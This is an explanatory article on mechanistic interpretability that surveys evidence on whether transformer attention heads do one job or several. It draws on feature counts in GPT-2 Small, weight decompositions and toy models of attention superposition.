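The highest-scoring features for head 2 in layer 10 suggested two very different behaviours. One was copying a digit from earlier in the text, as in the captions "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8". The other was predicting the random-looking characters at the end of a web address, such as a Twitter picture link.

The researchers then tested the head without the SAE. They built a synthetic dataset for each task, ablated each of the twelve heads in layer 10 in turn, and measured the change in loss. Ablating head 2 increased the loss most on both datasets. This confirms that the head contributes to both tasks, but does not show that it matters more than heads in other layers. Kissane and colleagues say that their method leaves the QK circuits unexplained, so it does not show what determines where the head attends in each task.

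### Reading jobs from the weights

A more recent method looks for a head's jobs in its matrices. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, use singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a weighted sum of rank-one terms. For the QK circuit it gives

W_QK = Σ_i λ_i q_i k_iᵀ

The q vectors are at right angles to each other, as are the k vectors. Term i raises the attention score when the destination vector points along q_i and the source vector points along k_i, and λ_i sets the size of the effect. The researchers decomposed the OV circuit in the same way. They then had a language model label the leading vectors based on the text that activated them most.

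In head 25 of layer 11 in Llama 3.2-1B, one query vector was labeled as relating to festivals, and its matching key vector as relating to months, holidays and seasonal events. In one example, the head attended from "pumpkin" to "Halloween", and setting this pair's weight λ to zero weakened that attention. Another pair in the same head concerned places. Its query vector was for phrases such as "from [place]", and its key vector's label included abbreviations such as NY and TX.

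Cho and colleagues scored each label by how well it predicted which texts would activate its vector. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.14, the holiday pair scored 0.96 and 1.00, and the place pair 0.85 and 0.67. High scores are weak evidence on their own, because automatic labelling can produce plausible descriptions even of random directions, as they acknowledge. Changing the attention scores in an example is also weaker evidence of a job than measuring the effect on the model's predictions.

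They also accept that a singular vector may not correspond to one meaning. The invented head with the bracket and verb jobs shows how this can happen. Let q₊ = (q₁ + q₂)/√2 and q₋ = (q₁ − q₂)/√2, and define k₊ and k₋ in the same way. The head's QK circuit has one term for each job, but multiplying out shows that it also equals a different sum:

8 q₁k₁ᵀ + 8 q₂k₂ᵀ = 8 q₊k₊ᵀ + 8 q₋k₋ᵀ

Both sides are valid singular value decompositions of the same matrix, but every vector on the right mixes brackets with verbs. If the two terms had different weights, the decomposition would recover the two jobs in this example. In a real head, it could still mix them, because singular vectors are always at right angles and the directions for two jobs may not be.

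### How strong is the evidence?

To show that a head is polysemantic, researchers need evidence that the model uses it for each job and that the jobs are really different. There is good evidence that the line-width head's behaviours differ, since they separate in the queries, the keys and the outputs. But Luger and colleagues do not report ablating the head, so it is less clear what the model would lose if the head stopped linking the halves of years. Ablating head 2 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small shows that the model uses it in both tasks, but the claim that these are separate jobs rests mainly on how different they look to a person. The most precise interventions, at single positions, were done on the four-layer model, but that model is small and the prompts were simple.

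Kadem and Zheng explain why attention patterns alone cannot show what a head does. An explanation can be plausible, meaning it makes sense to a person, without being faithful to what the model uses. Linking "776" to "1" is plausible, but that doesn't show that the model uses the link. Ablation, which removes a head and measures the effect, is a better test of faithfulness, but it can miss a job that another head also does. Removing either head may have little effect, even though removing both would do serious harm.

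Tests on specially written prompts can also make a head's job look simpler than it is. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that attends between places. They wrote 185 sentences, each claiming that five cities were all in one country when one of them was not. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the misplaced city than to any of the others. This fits the head's weights, which make its query for a country point away from its keys for that country's own cities. In ordinary text, however, some of the head's behaviour had nothing to do with places, and some of it linked places in the same region when none was the odd one out. The researchers think they have isolated part of what the head does, but they cannot cleanly separate that part from the rest. The prompts used for the four-layer and GPT-2 heads could have had the same effect.

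Small models trained on artificial tasks avoid some of these problems, because researchers know in advance what the model has to compute. In *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026), researchers trained transformers on sequences produced by several independent hidden processes. The models represented the processes in orthogonal parts of the residual stream, but some heads still contributed to several processes, while others specialised in one. How the heads divided the work depended on the processes, the number of heads and the course of training. A head can therefore serve several computations that are independent by construction, so polysemanticity does not always mean that researchers have described a single job badly.

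### The test that no head has passed

Luger and colleagues proposed splitting a polysemantic head into single-job heads, but as of December 2026 no one appears to have done this with a real head. Splitting the line-width head would mean finding weights for a year head, a split-word head and a newline head, then checking that the three together reproduce the original head's output.

The test would be demanding because each new head, like the invented bracket head, would need somewhere harmless to attend when it had no job to do. The year head would also have to reproduce the unexplained cutoff at 1986. If the three heads failed to match the original, researchers would have to work out whether they had missed a fourth job or the three known jobs share parts of the computation.

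The closest attempt, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026), appeared a month before the proposal. It broke up the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method writes each matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces and tries to minimise the number of pieces needed for any given input. During training, it removes the supposedly unneeded pieces, including in combinations chosen to change the model's output the most, and penalises any change that results.

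Head 1 in layer 1, one of the heads the researchers examined, gives about 60 per cent of its attention to the previous token. This comes from a query piece and a key piece that are both active on almost every token. When they removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply. The same query piece also interacts with another key piece, which is active on about 16 per cent of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets, newlines and some common words. This interaction seems to make those tokens attend more to themselves.

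The method therefore separates two attention behaviours within one head, but it does not split the head into two heads with one job each. Both behaviours depend on the same query piece, and the pieces extend across several heads. The pair of pieces behind the previous-token behaviour has a similar effect in most of the layer's other heads, so splitting head 1 alone would divide a computation it seems to share with them.

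## How common are such heads, and what counts as a single job?

Researchers found the polysemantic heads described so far by studying heads one at a time, so these cases don't show how common such heads are. Only one published survey seems to have tried to count them across a whole language model. Kissane and colleagues inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and estimated that about 90 per cent do more than one job. The figure is rough, partly because it depends on how broadly one describes a job.

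### A count of every head in GPT-2 Small

The survey used the same SAEs that pointed to head 2 in layer 10. For each head, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the largest share of their length in that head's block. One of the researchers examined all ten by hand, looking at the text that activated each feature and the tokens it made more likely.

| The head's top ten features | Heads | Share |
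|---|---|---|
| All closely related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| More mixed | 118 | 81.9% |

The 90 per cent figure is based on counting only the 14 heads in the first row as candidates for having a single job. Including the eight heads in the second row lowers it to about 85 per cent. One of the 14 is head 11 in layer 4, whose ten features all fit a previous-token head. The survey also found induction, successor and duplicate-token heads that earlier studies had identified, so the method does pick up real roles.

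Kissane and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound. They argue that one unrelated feature is enough to show that a head has a second job, but that ten related features are only weak evidence that it has a single job. The features for a second job could easily fall outside the top ten.

But the method can also make heads look more mixed than they are. The reader may miss what ten features have in common, or the SAE may have learned a misleading feature. Some features are also unreadable, so they can't be assigned to any group. In random samples of 30 features per layer, the readable share ranged from 60 per cent in layer 8 to 97 per cent in layers 0, 2 and 4. If those rates applied independently to each of a head's top ten features, only about a quarter of heads would have ten readable ones. The rest could not be counted in the first row, even if they did a single job. This makes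 the lower bound less certain than it looks, though a head's top features may be easier to read than a random sample.

The survey also covers only what heads write, and only features that depend mostly on one head. No one appears to have repeated the count in a larger model, although two other surveys cover every head in some larger models.

### What a readable pattern leaves out

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduced a method called MAPS that uses only a model's weights. For each head it computes

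M = W_U W_OV W_E

where W_E holds the embeddings of all the tokens. The entry for tokens s and t estimates how much the head would raise the logit of t by attending to s. To describe a head, MAPS picks the 30 tokens whose embeddings the OV circuit lengthens most, relative to their original length. It lists the five tokens that each of these promotes most, and a language model, GPT-4o, then looks for a pattern in the resulting 150 pairs.

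Elhelo and Geva ran this on all 2,224 heads of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62 per cent of them. The share ranged from 60 to 96 per cent in the middle and upper layers, and from 20 to 60 per cent in the earliest and last layers. One pattern mapped a unit of time to a longer one, "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". People checked a sample and agreed with GPT-4o 80 per cent of the time about whether there was a pattern.

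These results are compatible with the GPT-2 Small survey, because a head with five jobs can still show one clear pattern. Thirty tokens are about 0.06 per cent of a vocabulary of 50,000, so the head that extends units of time could do something unrelated with almost any other token. MAPS also ignores the QK circuit, and it can't detect jobs that can't be described as pairs of tokens, such as tracking position.

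The Python programs that Hayes and colleagues fitted to attention patterns can miss a second job in a similar way. Suppose a head attends only to the first token at 95 of every 100 positions, and only to some other token at the remaining five. A program that always predicts the first token would overlap with the real pattern by 95/105, or about 90 per cent, while missing everything else the head does. In their three-billion-parameter Llama model, Hayes and colleagues describe heads much like this, which mostly attend to the first token but occasionally do something else. The best-fitting programs also tend to be generic. For 95.8 per cent of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 per cent in TinyLlama, the best program was written for a different head.

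### Do heads specialise as models grow?

MAPS can also detect particular jobs. Elhelo and Geva chose 20 relations in four categories: knowledge, such as country to capital; language, such as verb to past tense; translation; and simple algorithms, such as word to first letter. A head counted as implementing a relation if, for at least 15 per cent of the example pairs, the right answer was among the tokens it promoted most. For most relations, the cutoff was the top 10 tokens, or the top 25 in Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary.

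The model uses the heads that this test picks out. In Pythia 12B, removing the country-to-capital heads cut accuracy on capitals from 97 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of other heads left it at 95 per cent. Accuracy on control tasks barely changed. Elhelo and Geva also examined heads that earlier studies had named and found additional functions in every one.

Among the heads that implemented at least one relation, the share covering two or more categories was lower in larger models. It was 38 per cent in GPT-2 XL, 29 per cent in Phi-2, 20 per cent in two Pythia models and 11 per cent in Llama 3.1 70B. Hayes and colleagues found that their programs fitted the heads of larger models better, and therefore suspect that those heads also have narrower roles. Kadem and Zheng take the opposite view, that each head has more functions in larger models, but they offer no measurements.

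The MAPS trend is the better evidence, but it isn't conclusive. The list stayed at 20 relations as the models grew, and a larger model probably does many more things that aren't on the list. A head would then be less likely to handle two listed relations, even if each head did as many jobs as before. Llama 3.1 8B also scored 11 per cent despite its modest size, possibly because its heads share keys and values in groups. And the categories are broad, so a head that maps countries to both capitals and languages counts as having only one category.

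### How broad is a job?

Two heads in the GPT-2 Small survey show how much a head's label depends on who groups its features. Head 1 in layer 8 attends to prepositions and predicts them again. Its features involve different prepositions, such as "with", "from" and "to", but Kissane and colleagues listed it as a single-job candidate. The features of head 10 in layer 5 make words more likely when they suit the current context. Because some of the contexts were unrelated, the reader labelled this head polysemantic, though the researchers say one could also call it a general "context" head. Both heads apply one operation to many cases, but "preposition" is a more familiar category than "context".

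Counting SAE features still requires this judgement. Luger and colleagues point out that each feature of this type writes along only one direction, so a job with many possible outputs gets split across many features. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for one predicted token, and someone has to decide that they belong together.

A head's work can be divided even more finely, into individual rules. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) trained a separate SAE on each head in GPT-2 Small and tried to use rules to predict when each feature would be active. One illustrative rule is "[Canadian city] … speaks → English", which applies when a Canadian city appeared earlier and the current word is "speaks". Most features needed about 100 such rules for a good description.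 If each rule counted as a job, almost every head would have more than one.

Friedman and colleagues also found rules that switch a feature off, as "Montreal" might do for "English". These occur in more than a quarter of features even in the first layer. Someone who reads only the text that activates a feature most, as in the GPT-2 Small survey, will tend to miss these rules, because the feature is weak or inactive when they apply.

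### The answer-selection head

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) first described the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5. The researchers gave the model a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The correct answer was option B, 1945, and a small group of heads attended to that option because its tokens carried "correct answer" features. This effect was strongest when the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question, but a constant term in the query made these heads attend more to correct answers in any context. When the researchers weakened the features on option B and added them to another option, the model's answer changed. They warned that their labels described what the heads did on that prompt and might not hold elsewhere.

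Luger and colleagues then ran one of these heads on ordinary text, and none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. The head was also active when the model classified sentiment and when it followed a dialogue between two speakers. Each context involved completely different features. For example, the query feature for multiple-choice questions never occurred with the key feature for sentiment.

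The head has at least three jobs if judged by its features. Luger and colleagues lean towards counting these as one job, because the head's key weights respond in nearly the same way to its various "relevant content" features, and its query weights respond in nearly the same way to the query-side features. They describe the head more broadly as helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the model is about to mention, but they have checked only a handful of examples.

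A study of translation raises the same question with less evidence about the weights. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that modifying some heads' attention improved accuracy across several language pairs and different problems, such as choosing the right pronoun. The study calls these heads "general-purpose" and infers that their output includes a component useful for several tasks. The accuracy gains would be equally consistent with heads that do several separate jobs.

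### Loose and strict induction

A broader description of an induction head can show that apparently unrelated behaviours are the same. Luger and colleagues studied a head in Haiku 3.5 that performs ordinary induction but also behaves differently in poetry. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not appeared before. The query contains a feature for the "ee" sound at the end of a line, and the key contains a feature for a line break after that sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as it would in literal induction. In this case, the head performs induction by matching a sound rather than a token.

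Researchers have found other heads that match words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. These fuzzier heads tend to be in the middle layers, while induction heads in early layers often copy literally. Describing them all as matching some feature and copying what came next is accurate, but it doesn't predict which features a particular head will match, so it can't replace a description of that head.

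The opposite problem occurs in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, where two heads share the label "induction head" but behave differently. Kissane and colleagues noticed that the top features of head 1 involved repeated phrases of two or more tokens, while those of head 5 usually needed only one repeated token. They tested this on random tokens, measuring each head's average attention to the token that induction would predict. Head 1 scored below 0.3 when only one token matched and above 0.7 when two or more did. Head 5 scored 0.7 with a single matching token.

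They then took real text in which at least two tokens matched and replaced one so that only the last token still matched. Head 1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5 still scored 0.43. Both heads pass the usual induction test because it repeats a whole random sequence, which makes almost every match long. Cho and colleagues object more generally to sorting heads under separate names, because it hides how the heads are related. These two heads respond differently to the same text but share most of a mechanism.

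### Copy suppression as a single rule

Head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, the copy-suppression head described earlier, once seemed to have two narrow, strange jobs. In sentences that the model had to complete with one of two names, the head lowered the logit of the correct name. On repeated random tokens, it lowered the logit of the token that induction would predict. It scored highest of all the model's heads on both tests.

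McDougall and colleagues argue that copy suppression explains both results, because in each case earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text. If they are right, the two apparent jobs are one job observed on two kinds of prompt. In other models, heads that scored higher on one test also tended to score higher on the other, which fits this explanation.

To check the rule on ordinary web text, they sampled from the 5 per cent of predictions that the head improved most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. A case counted as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

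- A token already in the text was among the model's ten leading predictions before the head acted.
- That token was one of the two the head attended to most.
- Its logit was among the ten that the head lowered most.

Of the sampled cases, 80 per cent met all three conditions. A simpler rule would be that the head attends to tokens identical to the current one. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them, so the two rules could be hard to tell apart. But the head's QK circuit matched a token much more strongly to a prediction of that token than to the same token as input.

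This is probably the best evidence that a head in a real language model has one main role. In the 1 per cent of predictions where the head mattered most, the hypothesis accounted for 88.1 per cent of its effect, compared with about 77 per cent overall. The hypothesis therefore fits less well where the head has less effect, and the head could still have a weak or rare second job there.

### How to tell one general rule from many special ones

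Sometimes the weights can separate two explanations that ordinary text cannot. Take a simplified answer-selection head. Let q₁ and q₂ be the query features for "about to answer a question" and "about to name a sentiment", and let k₁ and k₂ be the key features for "correct answer" and "correct sentiment". All four have length one and are at right angles. With two separate rules, the QK circuit might be

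W_QK = 8 q₁k₁ᵀ + 8 q₂k₂ᵀ

With one general rule, it might be

W_QK = 8 (q₁ + q₂)(k₁ + k₂)ᵀ

Both circuits give a score of 8 when a question query is paired with its answer or a sentiment query with its label. They differ only when a question query is paired with a sentiment label, which scores 0 in the first circuit and 8 in the second. If ordinary text never combines these two features, no attention pattern will reveal the difference, but a researcher can still calculate the missing score from the weights. Luger and colleagues' finding about the key weights is similar evidence, because when two features produce nearly the same key, any query that matches one will match the other.

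Kamath and colleagues found the opposite result in some of Haiku's induction heads. Their prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends with "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". A feature for "Mary" matched one for "the token after Mary", and a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle in the query matched the same feature in the key. Pairs that mixed features from the two matches contributed little, so the heads were using at least two rules that led to the same token.

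This test would oddly give an induction head a separate job for every token, because the head should not match "Mary" with "the token after Tom". It makes sense to call these one job because a short description predicts all of the head's matches, including those in random sequences that the model has never seen.

Predicting what a head does on new cases is therefore a better test, and it can provide evidence for or against a general rule. For example, the line-width head's cutoff at 1986 is evidence against a general rule for linking the halves of a year.

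Luger and colleagues' head that links places gave a more encouraging result, because an apparent exception fit the head's usual pattern, at least roughly, once the researchers looked at features as well as tokens. In lists of cities, the head attends from a country to the city that doesn't belong to it. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". But an earlier head had written Zambian features at the "a", suggesting that the place-linking head was again connecting a country to something from a different one. If so, changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" should weaken the attention, and it did, from 0.87 to 0.08. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27.

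*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) offers another way to compare cases. It divides the space where queries and keys interact into small, interpretable subspaces. A head attends strongly when features of the query and key align in one of these subspaces. If a fuzzy induction head matched rhymes and identical words in the same subspace, that would suggest it follows one rule, while separate subspaces would suggest two.

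Researchers can also change details of the text that a general rule should ignore. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tests heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous word from its context. In a model with 14 million parameters, changing the words' position or part of speech often disrupted these heads, so they may do something narrower that happens to help with ambiguous words. The corresponding heads in a 410-million-parameter model were much more robust, which makes them better candidates for a general role. It is still unclear whether even these heads respond specifically to ambiguous words or help the model interpret any word in context.

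## Can one job be spread over several heads?

Researchers have shown in toy models and in a small language model that several heads in one layer can carry out a single computation together. Many also suspect that layers in large models do more attention jobs than they have heads. In May 2026, however, Luger and colleagues wrote that they had no confirmed example of a job hidden across heads in a real language model. These ideas often share a name, but they need different evidence.

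A computation is distributed if several heads carry it out jointly, even if the layer has enough heads to give each computation its own. Attention superposition is the narrower case in which a layer performs more attention computations than it has heads, by spreading them over heads that also do other things. Bushnaq and colleagues use the term only for this case and note that distributed computation may not always involve it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* likewise treats superposition as only one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons and heads.

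If a job is only distributed across heads, a researcher may be able to find those heads and study them as one unit. But under attention superposition, each head belongs to several groups, so sorting the heads into separate groups won't separate the jobs.

### Three phrases in two heads

Researchers call patterns like "keep … in mind" skip-trigrams, because they involve three tokens and can skip any amount of text between the first and the second. One head cannot complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" without errors, but two heads can. A layer with only two heads would run short if the model also had to complete "keep … on track".

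Suppose each head affects all three final words. When head 1 attends fully to "keep", it changes the logits of "mind", "bay" and "track" by +6, −6 and +2. When head 2 does, it changes them by −6, +6 and +2. Head 1 attends to "keep" from "in", head 2 does so from "at", and both do so from "on". Otherwise, each head attends to the first token in the text and writes nothing.

| Current token | Heads attending to "keep" | Change for "mind" | Change for "bay" | Change for "track" |
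|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | +6 | −6 | +2 |
| at | 2 | −6 | +6 | +2 |
| on | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0 | +4 |

If these were the only possible next words and started out equally likely, the model would give the right word a probability of 98 per cent after "in" or "at" and 96 per cent after "on". After "on", the heads' large effects on "mind" and "bay" cancel, while their small effects on "track" add up.

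Neither head can complete "keep … on track" alone. Without head 2, the model would predict "on mind", and without head 1 it would predict "on bay". Someone who studied only head 1 would probably call it a "keep in mind" head and might dismiss its small effect on "track" as noise.

Two heads can handle even more phrases if they attend to "keep" with intermediate strengths. Give each preposition j an angle θ_j between 0 and 90 degrees. From that preposition, head 1 attends to "keep" with weight cos θ_j and head 2 with weight sin θ_j. At full attention, the two heads raise the logit of completion k by R cos θ_k and R sin θ_k. After preposition j, the total change for completion k is

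R (cos θ_j cos θ_k + sin θ_j sin θ_k) = R cos(θ_j − θ_k)

This is largest when k is the completion that belongs to j. With three evenly spaced phrases, the right completion leads the next best by at least 0.29R. With ten phrases, the lead can be as small as 0.015R, so the heads would have to write about 19 times as strongly to keep the same margin. Feature superposition involves a similar trade-off.

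### What trained toy models do

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) reported that small models learn to share heads in this way. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. Like the "keep" phrases, these shared a first token but ended differently. When there were more skip-trigrams than heads, the models spread each skip-trigram over at least two heads. The researchers concluded that studying one head in isolation could be misleading.

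A follow-up study trained a four-head layer on five skip-trigrams. For four of them, a single head was enough to produce the right answer, whichever other heads the researchers removed. The fifth needed all four heads. The researchers then trained an eight-head layer to reproduce the first layer's output, with a penalty when several heads attended between the same two tokens. In the new layer, one head was enough for each skip-trigram.

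But a large number of skip-trigrams may not require a large number of jobs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) described a method that lets two heads handle many skip-trigrams exactly. In the "keep" example, it works as follows:

1. Head 0 attends from the current token to itself and raises the completion that would be right if "keep" had appeared. At "in", it always raises "mind".
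2. Head 1 attends to "keep" if it is present and writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, head 1 attends to the current token and lowers the same completion by the same amount.

If "keep" is present, "mind" therefore becomes more likely after "in". If it is absent, the two effects cancel. The same two heads can handle any number of prepositions, because what they write depends on the current token. Described this way, the layer has only two jobs: suggesting a completion and cancelling it unless "keep" has appeared. Anthropic's researchers were no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right description of their earlier example. They also noted that trained models did not divide the work this neatly. Each head handled some of the skip-trigrams, so the two jobs were not split between separate heads even when the layer had enough heads to do so.

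A different toy model shows how heads can combine information from several tokens. In *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe (2023) trained two heads on sequences that contained exactly two tokens from the set 1 to 4, possibly the same token twice. At the end of the sequence, the model had to give an answer that depended on the pair. Ignoring order, there were ten possible pairs.

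Each head attended to only one of the two tokens, following a fixed order of priority. One head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other used the reverse order, so together they always covered both tokens. Suppose the sequence contains 3 and 4. The first head attends to 3, which implies that there is no 2, so it raises the answers for the pairs 3-3, 3-4 and 3-1. The second head attends to 4, which implies that there is no 1, so it raises the answers for 4-4, 4-3 and 4-2. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads raise.

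Here too, counting rules overstates the number of jobs. Greenspan and Wynroe note that a single head with at least four dimensions can solve the task. For example, it can attend equally to both tokens, with each token raising the score of every answer whose pair includes it, and raising it slightly more if the pair repeats that token. The right answer then has the highest total. In the trained model, two heads shared this job, although the task didn't require it.

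In January 2024, Anthropic's researchers built a toy model with a fixed set of five jobs. Each job was an "attentional feature", equivalent to one head with its own attention pattern and OV circuit. The researchers then trained a model to combine the five patterns into two, and the five OV circuits in the same way, while reproducing the original output as closely as possible. The five features formed a regular geometry like the one in earlier toy models of feature superposition. This happened when the OV circuits were sparse (most of their entries were zero), but mostly not when they were dense.

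This comes closest to the strict definition, but the setup was artificial. The model received the true attention patterns as input, so it did not have to learn where to attend. A nonlinear function applied to the heads' combined output could also remove some of the interference. Luger and colleagues at Anthropic say it is unclear whether any of these toy models, including Anthropic's own, captures something real heads do.

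### Limiting each feature to one head

Jermyn and colleagues looked for attention superposition in an 18-layer language model using multi-token transcoders. This kind of transcoder learns to reproduce the output of an attention layer, or the residual stream after the layer, using a small number of features at a time. Its encoder computes each feature's activation at every token, as an ordinary SAE's does, but the transcoder can then move those activations between tokens.

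To do this, it mixes the attention patterns of the model's own heads. Let A^h_ij be the attention that head h gives from position i to position j, and let z_k(j) be the activation of feature k at position j. The transcoder gives the feature its own attention pattern,

P^k_ij = Σ_h c_kh A^h_ij

where the weights c_kh can be positive or negative. It then computes the feature's activation at position i as Σ_j P^k_ij z_k(j), and a decoder turns this into a vector. An extra pattern that attends only from each token to itself lets a feature stay where it is. The related method Lorsa learns new attention patterns instead of mixing existing ones.

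The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features each. Many of the features had clear attention patterns. One attended to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on heads the researchers already knew were induction heads. Several features often used almost the same mixture of heads.

Jermyn and colleagues then trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce the model equally well. Its features also looked worse and attended much more often between tokens with no obvious connection. They called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, partly because the transcoders mix attention patterns in the same way as their 2024 toy model. They also asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

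The result is better evidence for distributed computation than for superposition. Suppose two heads move the same information and write it in the same direction, which could happen in a layer with heads to spare. An ordinary transcoder can represent this with one feature, while the restricted version needs two. But the restriction would make no difference in the three-phrase example, which is a case of superposition if each phrase counts as a job. One feature per head would reproduce the output exactly, and no mixture of the two patterns could do it with fewer features.

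Polysemantic heads could also explain part of the gap. A feature restricted to one head has to use that head's entire attention pattern, including the parts that serve other jobs. A feature that mixes several heads can cancel some of that unwanted attention by subtracting another head's pattern. The restricted features can't do this, which might be why they so often connected unrelated tokens.

To show superposition in the strict sense, the researchers would also need to know how many attention jobs the layer performs. They can't get this from the number of transcoder features, because a single induction head can move thousands of features using the same attention pattern. Grouping features that use similar mixtures of heads didn't give a count either. When Jermyn and colleagues tried it, the group sizes followed a smooth power law, with no natural point at which to stop dividing the groups.

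### Sharing across layers

A job might also be shared between heads in different layers. To look for this, Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the value vectors that heads compute before averaging. One SAE covered all the heads in layer 4, another those in layer 10, and a third both layers together. They chose these layers because the clearest induction heads were there.

At the same level of error, the two-layer SAE needed about half as many active features as the two single-layer SAEs combined. This is close to what we would expect if most features described information present in both layers. The researchers considered it significant evidence that attention represents information across layers.

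However, this does not show that heads in the two layers do the same job. The residual stream can carry information unchanged from layer 4 to layer 10, so heads in both layers may read the same fact about a token and use it for different purposes. Value vectors also contain no information about where heads attend. Induction heads copy the tokens they attend to, so some overlap between the layers is not surprising.

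### A shared rule in a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues found more direct evidence of distributed computation when they used adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) to split the weights of a small language model into rank-one pieces. The model has four layers with six heads each, and they decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and the model needed about 205 of them on average at each token.

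The method does not assume that a piece belongs to one head. A layer's query matrix stacks the query matrices of all its heads, so a piece can act in several heads at once. Let v_c be the direction that query piece c reads from the stream, and let u_c^h be what it writes in head h. Define v_d and u_d^h in the same way for key piece d. Together, the two pieces add the following amount to head h's attention score from position i to position j:

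(x_i · v_c) (u_c^h · u_d^h) (v_d · x_j)

The outer factors measure how strongly the two tokens trigger the rule. Only the middle factor differs between heads, and it can also depend on the distance between the tokens, because this model encodes position by rotating queries and keys.

In layer 1, every query and key piece was spread over more than one head. Bushnaq and colleagues say this is only weak evidence of distributed computation, because a piece can have some weight in a head without affecting what the head does. They therefore looked at particular behaviours.

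The clearest example of a job spread over several heads was attention to the previous token, which, as described earlier, depends on one query piece and one key piece. In several heads, including head 1, these two pieces interact most strongly at short distances. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any of the other query pieces had no distinguishable effect.

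That query piece also interacts with other key pieces, so this ablation alone does not identify the pair. The researchers also subtracted only the pair's contribution from the attention scores. Attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head where it had been moderate or strong. This is good evidence that several heads share one rule for where to attend. Both tests measured only attention, so they do not show how much the rule affects the model's predictions.

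The heads seem to copy mostly different information from the previous token, perhaps because one head can read only 128 dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the parts of the residual stream that the heads' OV circuits read and write. The parts they read overlapped about as much as expected by chance or slightly less, and the parts they wrote overlapped about as much as expected by chance or slightly more. These heads share one job if a job is defined by where a head attends, but they may have several related jobs if the definition also includes what the head copies.

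Other rules vary more between heads. One pair of pieces makes tokens attend to earlier punctuation, line breaks and similar boundaries. It reaches back many tokens in head 4 but only a few in heads 0 and 5. Another query piece makes verbs such as "is" and "seems" attend to an earlier "it" or "there". This rule acts mostly in head 3, with a smaller effect in head 5 and almost none in the other four heads, so studying head 3 alone would capture most of it.

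The number of pieces in layer 1 does not show superposition, and Bushnaq and colleagues do not claim that it does. The layer uses 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces, far more than its six heads, but each head has 128 dimensions, enough for all 63 pieces to have their own directions at right angles.

The decomposition is also imperfect. When the researchers kept only the pieces that the method marked as important for each token, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12 per cent of its training. They also searched for harmful ways to restore some of the supposedly unimportant pieces. After 20 steps of this search, the model's predictions had changed moderately, but after 160 steps they bore little relation to the original model's predictions.

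### Only the total matters

Researchers don't know in advance which computations a layer should perform on language, but they can know this for artificial data. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) generated sequences from five independent hidden processes. At each step, three of the processes each produced one of three symbols, and the other two each produced one of four. Each combination of five symbols became one token, giving 432 possible tokens. The model received only the token numbers, with no indication that five processes had produced them.

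To predict the next token, the model must track what the sequence reveals about each process. The trained models tracked each process separately, which takes 10 dimensions, rather than tracking every combination of hidden states together, which would take 242. About ten dimensions held 95 per cent of the variation in their activations, and each process had its own part of the stream, at right angles to the others. A wider model, with room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

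*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* examines whether attention heads divide up this kind of work as neatly, and they often do not. The task determines what information must reach each process's part of the stream, but any combination of heads can supply it, because the stream adds up their outputs and only the total has to be right.

Suppose there are two processes and two heads. Process A's update needs information mainly from the previous token, and process B's mainly from three tokens back. Each head could handle one process, or the heads could attend as shown in the first two rows below, with OV circuits that scale what they copy by different amounts for each process.

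| | 1 token back | 2 tokens back | 3 tokens back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of head 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attention of head 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total for process A (1.5 × head 1 − 0.5 × head 2) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total for process B (1.5 × head 2 − 0.5 × head 1) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Neither head's attention pattern matches what either process needs. For example, head 1 gives 20 per cent of its attention to the token three positions back, which process A does not use. Head 2 cancels that contribution.

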